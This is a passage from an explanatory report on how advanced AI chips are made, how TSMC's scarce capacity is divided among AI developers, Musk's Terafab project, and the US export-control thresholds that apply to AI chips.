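# Advanced Chip Fabrication, Competition in Frontier AI, and Geopolitics

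## How an AI chip is made and who controls each step

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these systems by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, called AI accelerators. This computing power is usually called compute, and it is measured by the number of operations available or used. One company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the advanced chips, and it depends on a handful of other firms for its machines and for the memory that sits beside each processor. Access to these companies has become a matter of commercial rivalry and foreign policy because it is very difficult to build frontier AI without the chips.

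More compute has produced better models. A language model learns by predicting text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, after each error, and more compute lets a developer train a model with more parameters on more text. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that prediction error fell smoothly as compute grew over many orders of magnitude, and researchers at DeepMind worked out in 2022 how best to split a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. Developers have since made further gains by using more compute to train models on problems with checkable answers and to let them reason for longer before answering. These are observed regularities and may not hold. Better algorithms also get more out of the same hardware, but the developers at the frontier have been among the largest users of compute.

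### From design to wafer

Engineers at a chip designer lay out an accelerator's billions of transistors with software that comes mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The designer then pays a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, to make the chip. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) traces this division of labour to 1987, when Morris Chang, a veteran of Texas Instruments, founded TSMC to make chips only for other firms. American and European firms could therefore hand over their designs without helping a competitor.

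The four largest designers of AI chips are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that in 2025 they took over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging, both of which frontier AI chips need. That is a reasonable proxy for their share of the AI chip market. Nvidia and AMD sell to outside customers, while Google and Amazon design mainly for their own data centres.

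Before finishing a layout, the designer must commit to a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres (5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm) or by TSMC's codes (N5, N3, N2), and a smaller number means a more advanced node. The labels do not describe the physical size of every feature, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. AI chips do not always use the newest node. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use variants of TSMC's 5 nm generation, Amazon's Trainium2 uses 5 nm, and AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU use 3 nm.

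Lithography largely determines which nodes a foundry can reach. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer of the chip onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work use 193 nm light, and both ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan sell them. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, and only ASML sells them. A foundry can print fine features with DUV alone by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. Chinese foundries have to use this method because export controls keep EUV machines out of China.

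Owning ASML's latest model, High-NA EUV, matters less than one might expect. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in October 2026 that TSMC would start using it only in 2030, after some competitors, and would lose nothing by waiting (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

In the factory, or fab, the foundry builds dozens of layers on the wafer by repeating a cycle of coating, exposing, etching and depositing. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and a few other companies supply further machines for this work. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical rectangular logic dies, which will do the arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, this work happens roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships.

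TSMC's share of this step depends on what is counted. Epoch AI puts it at about 90% of world production at advanced nodes, which for AI chips means 3 to 5 nm. Across all nodes, including the older ones used in cars and televisions, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung Foundry of South Korea at 5.9% and SMIC of China at 5.4%. Counterpoint Research's separate count had TSMC at 73% in the first quarter.

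Intel and Samsung, like TSMC, can make chips at the newest node. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, some months before the first device with a 2 nm chip from TSMC was due. Intel's was a laptop processor and Samsung's a phone processor. Both are much smaller than an AI die, which is an important difference.

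### Memory, packaging and the server

A fast processor sits idle unless data reach it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) deals with this by stacking DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and placing the stacks right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%. (The sum is 101%, presumably through rounding.)

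The ranking of HBM makers is less settled than TSMC's position. SK hynix had 58% one quarter earlier. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM sales against $7.6 billion. The figures are rough because Bernstein worked from regional export statistics, but technical problems would help explain a decline at SK hynix. The company had trouble with data signals in HBM4, the newest generation, and customers approved the product late.

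The overall DRAM market, which includes HBM, has a fourth sizeable maker, China's CXMT. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) puts CXMT's share at 9% in the third quarter and the combined share of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron at 88%. Counterpoint says CXMT's share could fall as the Korean firms begin to supply HBM4. HBM also uses foundry capacity. Newer HBM stacks sit on a logic die, and on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei listed these base dies among the uses for the company's 3 nm capacity.

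Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and HBM stacks into one unit. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places them side by side on a thin layer whose fine wiring carries data between them. Packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but according to industry figures used by Epoch AI, it rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, a nearly fivefold increase.

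Intel has a rival packaging method, EMIB, and TSMC's customers have shown interest in it. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei welcomed the alternative because TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. But in October he replied that TSMC already mass-produces packages five times the size of a reticle, the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and that he thought no other company could, though he was praising his own company's product.

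Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big designers took over 90% of both CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. The rest of the dies went into phones, laptops and other products. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year. Its estimates rest on revenue, guessed prices and estimated yields, and they probably understate the figures for Google and Amazon slightly, but no plausible error would close the gap between 12% and 90%. Wafers have since become short too. TrendForce found TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines fully booked by the second quarter of 2026.

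A server maker then mounts the packages on boards with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and assembles the boards into racks. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell and Supermicro all do this work. If one turns a customer away, the customer can go to another, so firms at this step have the least power over who builds frontier AI. A lack of electricity or an unfinished building at the data centre can still cause delay. Wei said in July that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' sites, down to the racks, to make sure its chips do not end up in storage.

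### Why a new entrant cannot catch up quickly

Wei said on the April call that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up to full output. An experienced chipmaker therefore needs three to five years in total. A new node takes longer. TSMC counts five to seven years from development through construction to volume production for A14, the successor to its 2 nm generation.

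TSMC's experience abroad supports Wei's claim, though he has an obvious interest in making the business sound hard to enter. TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in May 2020, and Focus Taiwan dates the start of commercial production there to the fourth quarter of 2024. That took about four and a half years, even though TSMC is the most experienced foundry in the world and had a working process to copy and American government support. It had trouble hiring in Arizona and, as Klingler-Vidra notes, flew in thousands of workers from Taiwan.

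An entrant also needs EUV machines. ASML builds only dozens a year, and established chipmakers order them well ahead. In July, just after ASML announced more EUV capacity for 2028, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked Wei whether competitors might take the extra machines and build large fabs of their own. Wei answered that money and government support were helpful, but that success depended on technology, manufacturing and customer trust. He added that a customer choosing a foundry must learn its process, run test chips and plan capacity with it, which takes about five years.

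The clearest measure of manufacturing skill is yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. In the simplest textbook model, defects fall on the wafer at random and yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. In a mature process with D = 0.1, a 1 cm² phone chip yields about 90%, and an 8 cm² AI die, close to the largest that a machine can print, yields about 45%. If a newcomer has D = 0.3, its phone chips still yield 74%, which may be enough to bring them to market, but its AI dies yield only 9%. Real figures are better because designers can switch off faulty sections of a die and sell the rest. Even so, a higher defect density reduces yield more for large dies than for small ones, so a company can have a 2 nm phone chip on sale and still be a long way from supplying accelerators. Counterpoint describes better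 2 nm yield as still Samsung Foundry's major target.

Packaging is also difficult. Nvidia's B200 joins two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Even if each of the ten attachments succeeded 99% of the time, about one package in ten would fail, and a failure can waste good logic dies and memory stacks.

Lowering D takes years of finding and removing small causes of error across hundreds of process steps, and little of that knowledge is in a form a rival could buy. Klingler-Vidra lists it as one reason Taiwan's industry is hard to replicate, along with dense supplier networks and an unmatched engineering workforce. Samsung has had enormous profits from memory to spend and Intel has the backing of the US government, but neither has yet taken the leading AI designers' main business from TSMC. Samsung's share of foundry revenue fell again in the second quarter of 2026.

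Terafab, a project of Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX, is the most ambitious attempt to start making chips from scratch. It plans to put every stage of production under one roof in Texas. Klingler-Vidra puts the expected cost at around $25 billion, while TSMC's capital budget for 2026 alone is $60–64 billion. By October TSMC was in talks about using Terafab's capacity, and Wei's one fixed condition was that TSMC must run the plant. The talks may fail, but that such a well-funded and urgent project would even consider this suggests that the ability to run a chip plant is scarcer than buildings and machines.

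### What a given number of chips can train

Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run, as of September 2025, was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI. Suppose that each accelerator can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak of Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers, and that the developer gets 40% of that peak in practice, because chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. The time for the run is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips, the speed of each and the utilisation:

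- With 100,000 chips: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.
- With 10,000 chips: ten times as long, or about four years.

The calculation assumes that every chip works on this one run throughout, that utilisation is the same in both clusters and that there are no long breakdowns. It leaves out the experiments before a large run and the chips that serve users afterwards. Using Blackwell chips in both clusters, which are more than twice as fast as H100s, would cut both times by more than half and leave their ratio unchanged.

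Nobody would spend four years on such a run, because the model would be obsolete well before it was finished. A developer with 10,000 chips would instead train for the same 145 days with a tenth of the compute, and try to make up the difference with better algorithms, more selective data or help from other people's models. These methods can make up some of the difference, but a developer with 100,000 chips can use most of them too.

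One company sells EUV machines, one foundry dominates its market, and three companies make HBM, so supply cannot expand quickly enough to satisfy every buyer. This shortage raises the questions of who gets the chips and how competition for them affects safety. Developers and governments that fear falling behind must also decide how carefully to test their systems and how far to trust each other.

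## How TSMC's capacity is divided among American AI developers

American AI developers get most of their chips through intermediaries. TSMC sells wafers and packaging to chip designers such as Nvidia, the designers sell accelerators to cloud companies, and the cloud companies rent them to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The amount of compute a developer can get therefore depends partly on agreements TSMC reached with other companies, often years earlier.

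### How TSMC decides who gets capacity

Customers first tell TSMC how many wafers they expect to need on each node. A new chip takes so long to design and test that these talks now begin at least two to three years before production, Wei said in January on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The large cloud companies, which mostly buy from TSMC's customers, also ask TSMC directly for capacity.

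TSMC compares the total of its customers' forecasts with its own estimate of the market, then builds for the demand it considers realistic. Wei told analysts on TSMC's July call that he believed each customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He said chief executives have to be aggressive, so their numbers are high. Some demand is probably also counted twice, because if Nvidia and AMD both expect to win the same data-centre order, both will include it in their forecasts.

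Forecasts do not reserve capacity, so chip designers sign purchase commitments to secure it, and some pay in advance. TSMC's accounts record deposits from customers who want to hold capacity, and Nvidia's annual reports list prepayments under supply agreements. Longer contracts became more attractive as the shortage grew. Liu (2026) reports in *Cloud AI chipmakers race to secure capacity with long-term deals* that chip design firms say technical strength and cost are no longer enough and that secured capacity now weighs heavily in the choice of a supplier.

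TSMC has raised prices, but by far less than the shortage would allow. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited a TrendForce report that advanced wafers would cost 5–10% more in 2027, and that customers who wanted more than their original allocation might pay up to 25% more for some of the extra capacity. TSMC has not confirmed this. Wei joked in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but said his customers could not survive it. He also said he envied the memory makers' gross margin of 86%, compared with TSMC's 67.7%.

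TSMC charges less than its customers would pay, so it has to choose among them by something other than price. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) calls the company a "kingmaker" for this reason. The paper, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells industry models to subscribers, finds that TSMC put AI customers ahead of consumer electronics in 2026. AI chips bring in more money because they use larger dies and more complex packaging, and they account for most of TSMC's growth. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, rose from 55% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 66% in the second quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 32% to 22%.

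Size and history still matter among TSMC's favoured customers. Supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) say that Nvidia and Apple continue to dominate its advanced capacity. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, recently gained more 3 nm capacity after it sent more AI designs to TSMC for production. TSMC also works with customers on the balance between accelerators and ordinary processors, since data centres need both.

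### Why TSMC did not build more

Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI was real. TSMC was about to spend $52–56 billion in a year, and a mistake would have been a disaster. He spent three or four months asking the cloud companies for evidence that AI was improving their business and checking their finances. He was satisfied by what he found, including that they were much richer than TSMC.

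Wei told analysts that the 2026 budget would add almost no output that year and only a little in 2027, and that TSMC was building for 2028 and 2029. Until then, it could only get more out of existing fabs, for example by converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. Demand kept rising, and by July TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, said Cliff Hou, its deputy co-chief operating officer. When an analyst suggested that month that demand at 3 nm and below exceeded supply by 30–50%, Wei declined to give a number but called the gap very big.

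Chiam and colleagues argue that the demand caught TSMC unprepared. The AI build-out began in late 2022, yet TSMC's capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025. In hindsight TSMC clearly built too little, but its caution was reasonable. A collapse in demand would leave it with empty fabs that cost tens of billions of dollars, while a shortage keeps its fabs full and very profitable. The main risk of building too little is that customers may help a competitor to grow. Wei said in July that he considers competition first in every such decision.

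### From a packaging shortage to a wafer shortage

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big designers used more than 90% of packaging capacity and more than 90% of high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. The view that packaging and memory were the main limits that year rests on this estimate. Epoch AI modeled the figures because the companies do not publish them.

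To estimate demand, Epoch AI infers the number of chips sold from company revenue and assumed prices, adds the chips in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, and multiplies by the wafer area, packaging and memory that each chip needs. To estimate the supply of wafers, it divides TSMC's published revenue for each node by an assumed price. For example, 3 nm revenue of $8.01 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, at $20,000 a wafer, gives about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for the same quarter, and Epoch AI's figures were 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's throughout the year. The packaging figures are less reliable, because Epoch AI takes year-end capacity from trade reports and assumes that it changed at a constant rate in between.

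The timing is also uncertain. Epoch AI's detailed method counts a wafer when TSMC completes it, about 10 weeks before the finished chip ships, but the gap is 16 weeks in its summary. Because the market is growing so fast, this difference changes the shares somewhat.

Advanced wafers became scarce in 2026, when the main AI designers converged on N3, TSMC's 3 nm generation. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3, AMD's MI350 and parts of AMD's MI400 all use it. Nvidia's new Vera processor and several network chips compete for the same wafers. Chiam and colleagues modelled AI at just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and projected 86% for 2027. AI's share rises partly because phone makers had already planned to move to 2 nm.

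Part of the rise from 12% to nearly 60% comes from a difference in what the two models measure. Epoch AI estimates four designers' accelerators as a share of all 3–5 nm output, while SemiAnalysis estimates accelerators, processors and network chips as a share of N3 output alone. SemiAnalysis's measure is more useful for 2026, because a designer whose chip needs N3 cannot use a spare 5 nm wafer. TSMC has run out of cleanroom space for more N3 equipment, so Chiam and colleagues expected that for two years a company could get more N3 wafers only if another gave some up.

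They also thought in March that the packaging shortage was easing, but they seem to have been wrong. In July, Wei still described packaging as a limit on his customers' growth, and in September Chen found 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity all short. Testing has also become a problem. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin could take up to seven times as long to test as Nvidia's Hopper. It also cites industry estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity will grow from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027. If capacity grows that much, wafers may again become a tighter limit than packaging.

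### What phone makers could give up

Phone chips are the obvious source of more N3 wafers for AI. Chiam and colleagues estimate that they will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If TSMC moved a quarter of these, about 109,000 wafers, to AI, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. Moving 5% would yield about 100,000 more Rubins or 300,000 more TPUs.

The 700,000 figure implies 6.4 GPUs per wafer, which is low. A wafer fits about 60 dies of the largest printable size. At the textbook yield of 45%, about 27 of them would work, enough for 13 GPUs with two dies each. The gap may be partly because some of the wafers are for the Vera processors and switches that go with the GPUs, but the estimate is still rough.

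Wafers alone would not be enough to make 700,000 Rubins. Each one needs eight stacks of HBM, or 5.6 million in total, as well as packaging capacity that TSMC does not have to spare. HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4. Ordinary DRAM has also become so profitable that memory makers have little reason to switch production to HBM unless AI customers pay more than their current contracts require.

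It is also unclear how many wafers phone makers will give up. Chiam and colleagues saw signs that rising memory prices would cut phone sales by a low double-digit percentage. Wei was less worried in January, because most of his phone customers make expensive models whose buyers are less sensitive to price. In the second quarter, TSMC's phone revenue fell 4% while total revenue rose 12%. Phone makers may have wanted fewer chips, or TSMC may have served AI customers first.

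### How five developers get their chips

Google has the most direct route to TSMC's capacity, because it designs its TPUs with help from the chip company Broadcom and uses most of them itself. The other four large American developers rely much more on other companies' chips. They usually measure their contracts in gigawatts of electrical power that the chips and data centres will draw. When Nvidia and OpenAI announced a 10-gigawatt plan in September 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would take four to five million GPUs, or 400,000–500,000 per gigawatt.

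The main agreements that developers announced from September 2025 to April 2026 were these:

| Developer | Date | Supplier | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2025 | Nvidia | Letter of intent for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | AMD | 6 GW of GPUs, with warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Broadcom | 10 GW of accelerators to OpenAI's own design, by the end of 2029 |
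| OpenAI | February 2026 | Amazon | About 2 GW of Trainium capacity |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | Google | Up to one million TPUs, with over 1 GW in 2026 |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | Microsoft, Nvidia | $30 billion of cloud computing on Nvidia chips |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Google, Broadcom | Several gigawatts of TPUs from 2027 |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Amazon | Up to 5 GW of capacity |
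| Meta | February 2026 | Nvidia | Millions of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs |
| Meta | February 2026 | AMD | Up to 6 GW of GPUs, with warrants for AMD shares |

OpenAI has spread its orders most widely. It first used Microsoft's cloud and now also rents from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the Broadcom agreement makes it a chip designer too. Not all of its announcements were firm orders. Under the letter of intent, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but in February 2026 it invested $30 billion as part of a larger funding round.

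Anthropic rents Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. It can move work between them if one runs short, but it depends on Google, which is its supplier, investor and competitor. Even with all three, Anthropic has not had enough compute. Chiam and colleagues report that it added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 alone, and they think it would have added more with more compute.

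Meta buys GPUs for its own data centres and also designs a chip, MTIA, which it makes in much smaller numbers. xAI, which Musk's SpaceX acquired in February 2026, has built its data centres around Nvidia's GPUs.

Buying from AMD or using its own Broadcom chip makes OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia but not on TSMC, which supplies all three designers with wafers, packaging or both. OpenAI's four agreements total about 28 GW, or 11 to 14 million accelerators at Huang's rate. Other developers have announced plans that require the same capacity, so the contracts are not a reliable delivery schedule.

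A new developer is in a much weaker position. Its orders would be too small to influence what AMD or Google requests from TSMC, and it probably cannot offer a supplier an attractive stake. Renting on the open market was hard in early 2026. SemiAnalysis asked every smaller cloud company it knew for a small cluster and found them all sold out, while prices rose even for Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. A newcomer that designs its own chip must wait several years for volume production and still needs an allocation.

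A new AI developer's most realistic option is an alliance with a large cloud company, which will usually want equity, influence or a long spending commitment in return. Otherwise it has to work on smaller models. Building a large cluster without such an alliance may still be possible. xAI, founded in 2023, had a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs the following year, but it had Musk's money and reputation and bought before the N3 shortage. When an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, in July about the company's dependence on a few large customers, he answered that AI had a lot of new players, but named none.

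### Samsung and Intel

Samsung and Intel offer designers a second source of chips, and the shortage has helped both. Samsung has won work on Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which Tesla is also developing with TSMC, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, according to Chiam and colleagues. Intel has the US government's support, so a designer that gives it work can also expect some political goodwill.

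Neither Intel nor Samsung can relieve the shortage of AI wafers soon. In January, Wei estimated that a designer needs three to five years to move to a new process and reach volume production, so a company that started with either in 2026 would not get large numbers of chips until 2029 to 2031. TSMC's own expansion should arrive sooner. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC plans to open 3 nm fabs in Tainan in the first halves of 2027 and 2028 and to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027.

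Packaging constraints can be eased more quickly, because a designer can have TSMC make the dies and another company assemble them. Google and Amazon are already adopting Intel's EMIB to different degrees for TPUs and Trainium. TSMC has also contracted GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, to make the wired layers for CoWoS under a five-year, $2 billion deal, but GlobalFoundries' output will not start to grow until 2028.

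### Terafab

Musk has chosen the most drastic remedy, building his own plant. Workers broke ground on Terafab's first phase in Grimes County, Texas, in October 2026. NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* puts the cost of this phase at $16.8 billion and of the whole project at $55 billion to $119 billion, far above earlier estimates of $25 billion. Shilov's (2026) *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* reports that Terafab will supply only Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. Other developers would benefit only if it freed some of TSMC's capacity.

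Musk believes established chipmakers are too cautious because they have so much capital at stake. According to 聯合新聞網's *馬斯克開金口 Terafab明年6月試產首顆測試晶片*, he told an audience on 18 November that Terafab would take large risks and improve quickly, and called this a hypothesis his companies had to make true. Wei's nervousness about overbuilding gives the argument some support, but neither Tesla nor SpaceX has made chips before.

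Terafab's production target is hard to believe. The company has told equipment makers that it wants to produce a million wafers a month after 2032, over 300,000 of them for logic and the rest for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 133,000 3 nm wafers a month at the end of 2025. A 2 nm production line with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month costs $25–35 billion, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. Making 300,000 logic wafers a month would therefore require 15 such lines, at a cost of $375–525 billion before any spending on memory. That is several times Terafab's largest published budget. At the same cost per wafer of capacity, the first phase's budget would pay for roughly 10,000–13,000 wafers a month.

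Terafab also needs a manufacturing process. It is working with Intel to adopt Intel's 2 nm and 1.4 nm technology, and in early October Musk confirmed talks with TSMC as well. The two sides soon publicly disagreed about who would run the factory. Shilov (2026), in *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, reports that Musk rejected rumours of a TSMC takeover and suggested that TSMC might sublease some cleanroom space. On 15 October, Wei set his condition that TSMC run the plant, and five days later Musk repeated that Terafab would operate its own plants, according to Observer.

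TSMC would risk exposing its process and know-how in a plant run by a customer, especially if Intel's engineers also worked there. Musk wants a supply that no outside company can ration, and he would lose that control if TSMC ran the factory. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* describes a compromise in which Terafab owns the site and TSMC leases and runs some of the lines, but says this would be extremely complicated if Terafab used Intel's process in the same plant.

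By November there was no agreement, but Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen*, relayed a report from the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES that Musk might let TSMC build and run the plant after all. Later that month Musk was still aiming for a test chip in June 2027 and volume production by the end of 2028, dates he has called very aggressive.

TSMC has applied for tax relief on a fab of its own in neighbouring Brazos County. Under the plan, construction would begin in 2027 and production in 2031, by which time a 2 nm fab would be at least a generation behind TSMC's best. The application does not oblige TSMC to buy the land or build anything.

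## The United States' controls on AI chips and foundry orders

A Chinese company that wants TSMC to make an AI chip usually needs a licence from the US government, even though TSMC is Taiwanese and would make the chip in Taiwan. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and administers export controls, decides whether to grant one. BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and has since revised them several times, mostly because companies found ways around them.

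### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. A foreign-made chip falls under the rule if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. TSMC's AI chips meet this test because their designers use American software and TSMC builds them partly with American machines. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a company would find it extremely challenging to exceed the US performance thresholds without American tools.

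The US government applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the rule to all sufficiently powerful AI chips bound for China. American officials cannot inspect a fab in Taiwan at will, but BIS can fine a company that violates the rule up to twice the value of the transaction and forbid American firms to supply the company. TSMC could not run its fabs for long without American spare parts, software and service engineers.

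BIS also requires a licence to send an advanced chip anywhere in the world if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The 22 embargoed countries, which American regulations call Country Group D:5, include China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

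For about a year, it was unclear whether the United States still required licences for AI chip sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The decision left doubt about older requirements that the scheme had absorbed. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that it would require licences for Chinese-owned companies wherever they were. Trump administration officials dispute that there was ever a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies bought abroad in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

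### Measuring a chip's power

BIS decides which chips are powerful enough to control mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. The factor of 2 is there because BIS counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Chipmakers usually do too, so for most chips TPP is the advertised peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. If a chip supports several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

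Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can perform 156 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half, so the TPP is the same. The table gives the same calculation for the H100 and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. It also gives each chip's performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic die in square millimetres.

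| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS now calls TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 was just above the first threshold and exactly at the second. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so BIS had some reason to treat fast connections as a sign that a chip was meant for training.

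Nvidia needed to change only one of the two numbers, the connection speed. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and it later did the same to the H100 to make the H800. Both chips kept their full arithmetic speed. Slower connections lengthen training somewhat, but engineers can reduce the delay by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data.

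The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training as the ones it had banned. In October 2023, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the first rule's thresholds. The new rule dropped the connection-speed test and controlled every data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

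The density test closes an obvious way around the TPP limit. A designer could divide an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, which is below the limit of 4,800. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and BIS would control it. To stay below a density of 5.92 with a TPP of almost 4,800, a chip needs a die of about 811 mm². That is close to the largest printable size, so the designer has to pay for a very large die that delivers little performance.

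For chips somewhat below these limits, the 2023 rule created a second category, which exporters could ship to China if they first notified BIS and it did not object. This category covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 met neither definition because its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400 and its density is 9% below 3.2. Nvidia reached these figures by using the H100's large die and disabling most of its arithmetic capacity. It legally designed the H20 to fall just under the published thresholds, which shows the weakness of any fixed threshold. BIS later required a licence for the H20 anyway.

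### Why foundries need a different rule

Unlike Nvidia, which knows the TPP of the chips it sells, a foundry may not know the TPP of a chip it makes for a customer. According to the 2025 rule, the customer's contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The foundry may also send the finished dies to another company for packaging and never see the final product. In late 2024, dies that TSMC had made for another customer were found in Huawei's AI processors.

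BIS had already told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign. But a chip with fewer transistors can also exceed the performance thresholds. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have a packaging company combine them into a much more powerful chip.

In January 2025 BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. It told foundries to presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm generation or below is a controlled AI chip for data centres. A foundry then needs a licence to ship it to any country, unless it can rebut the presumption in one of these ways:

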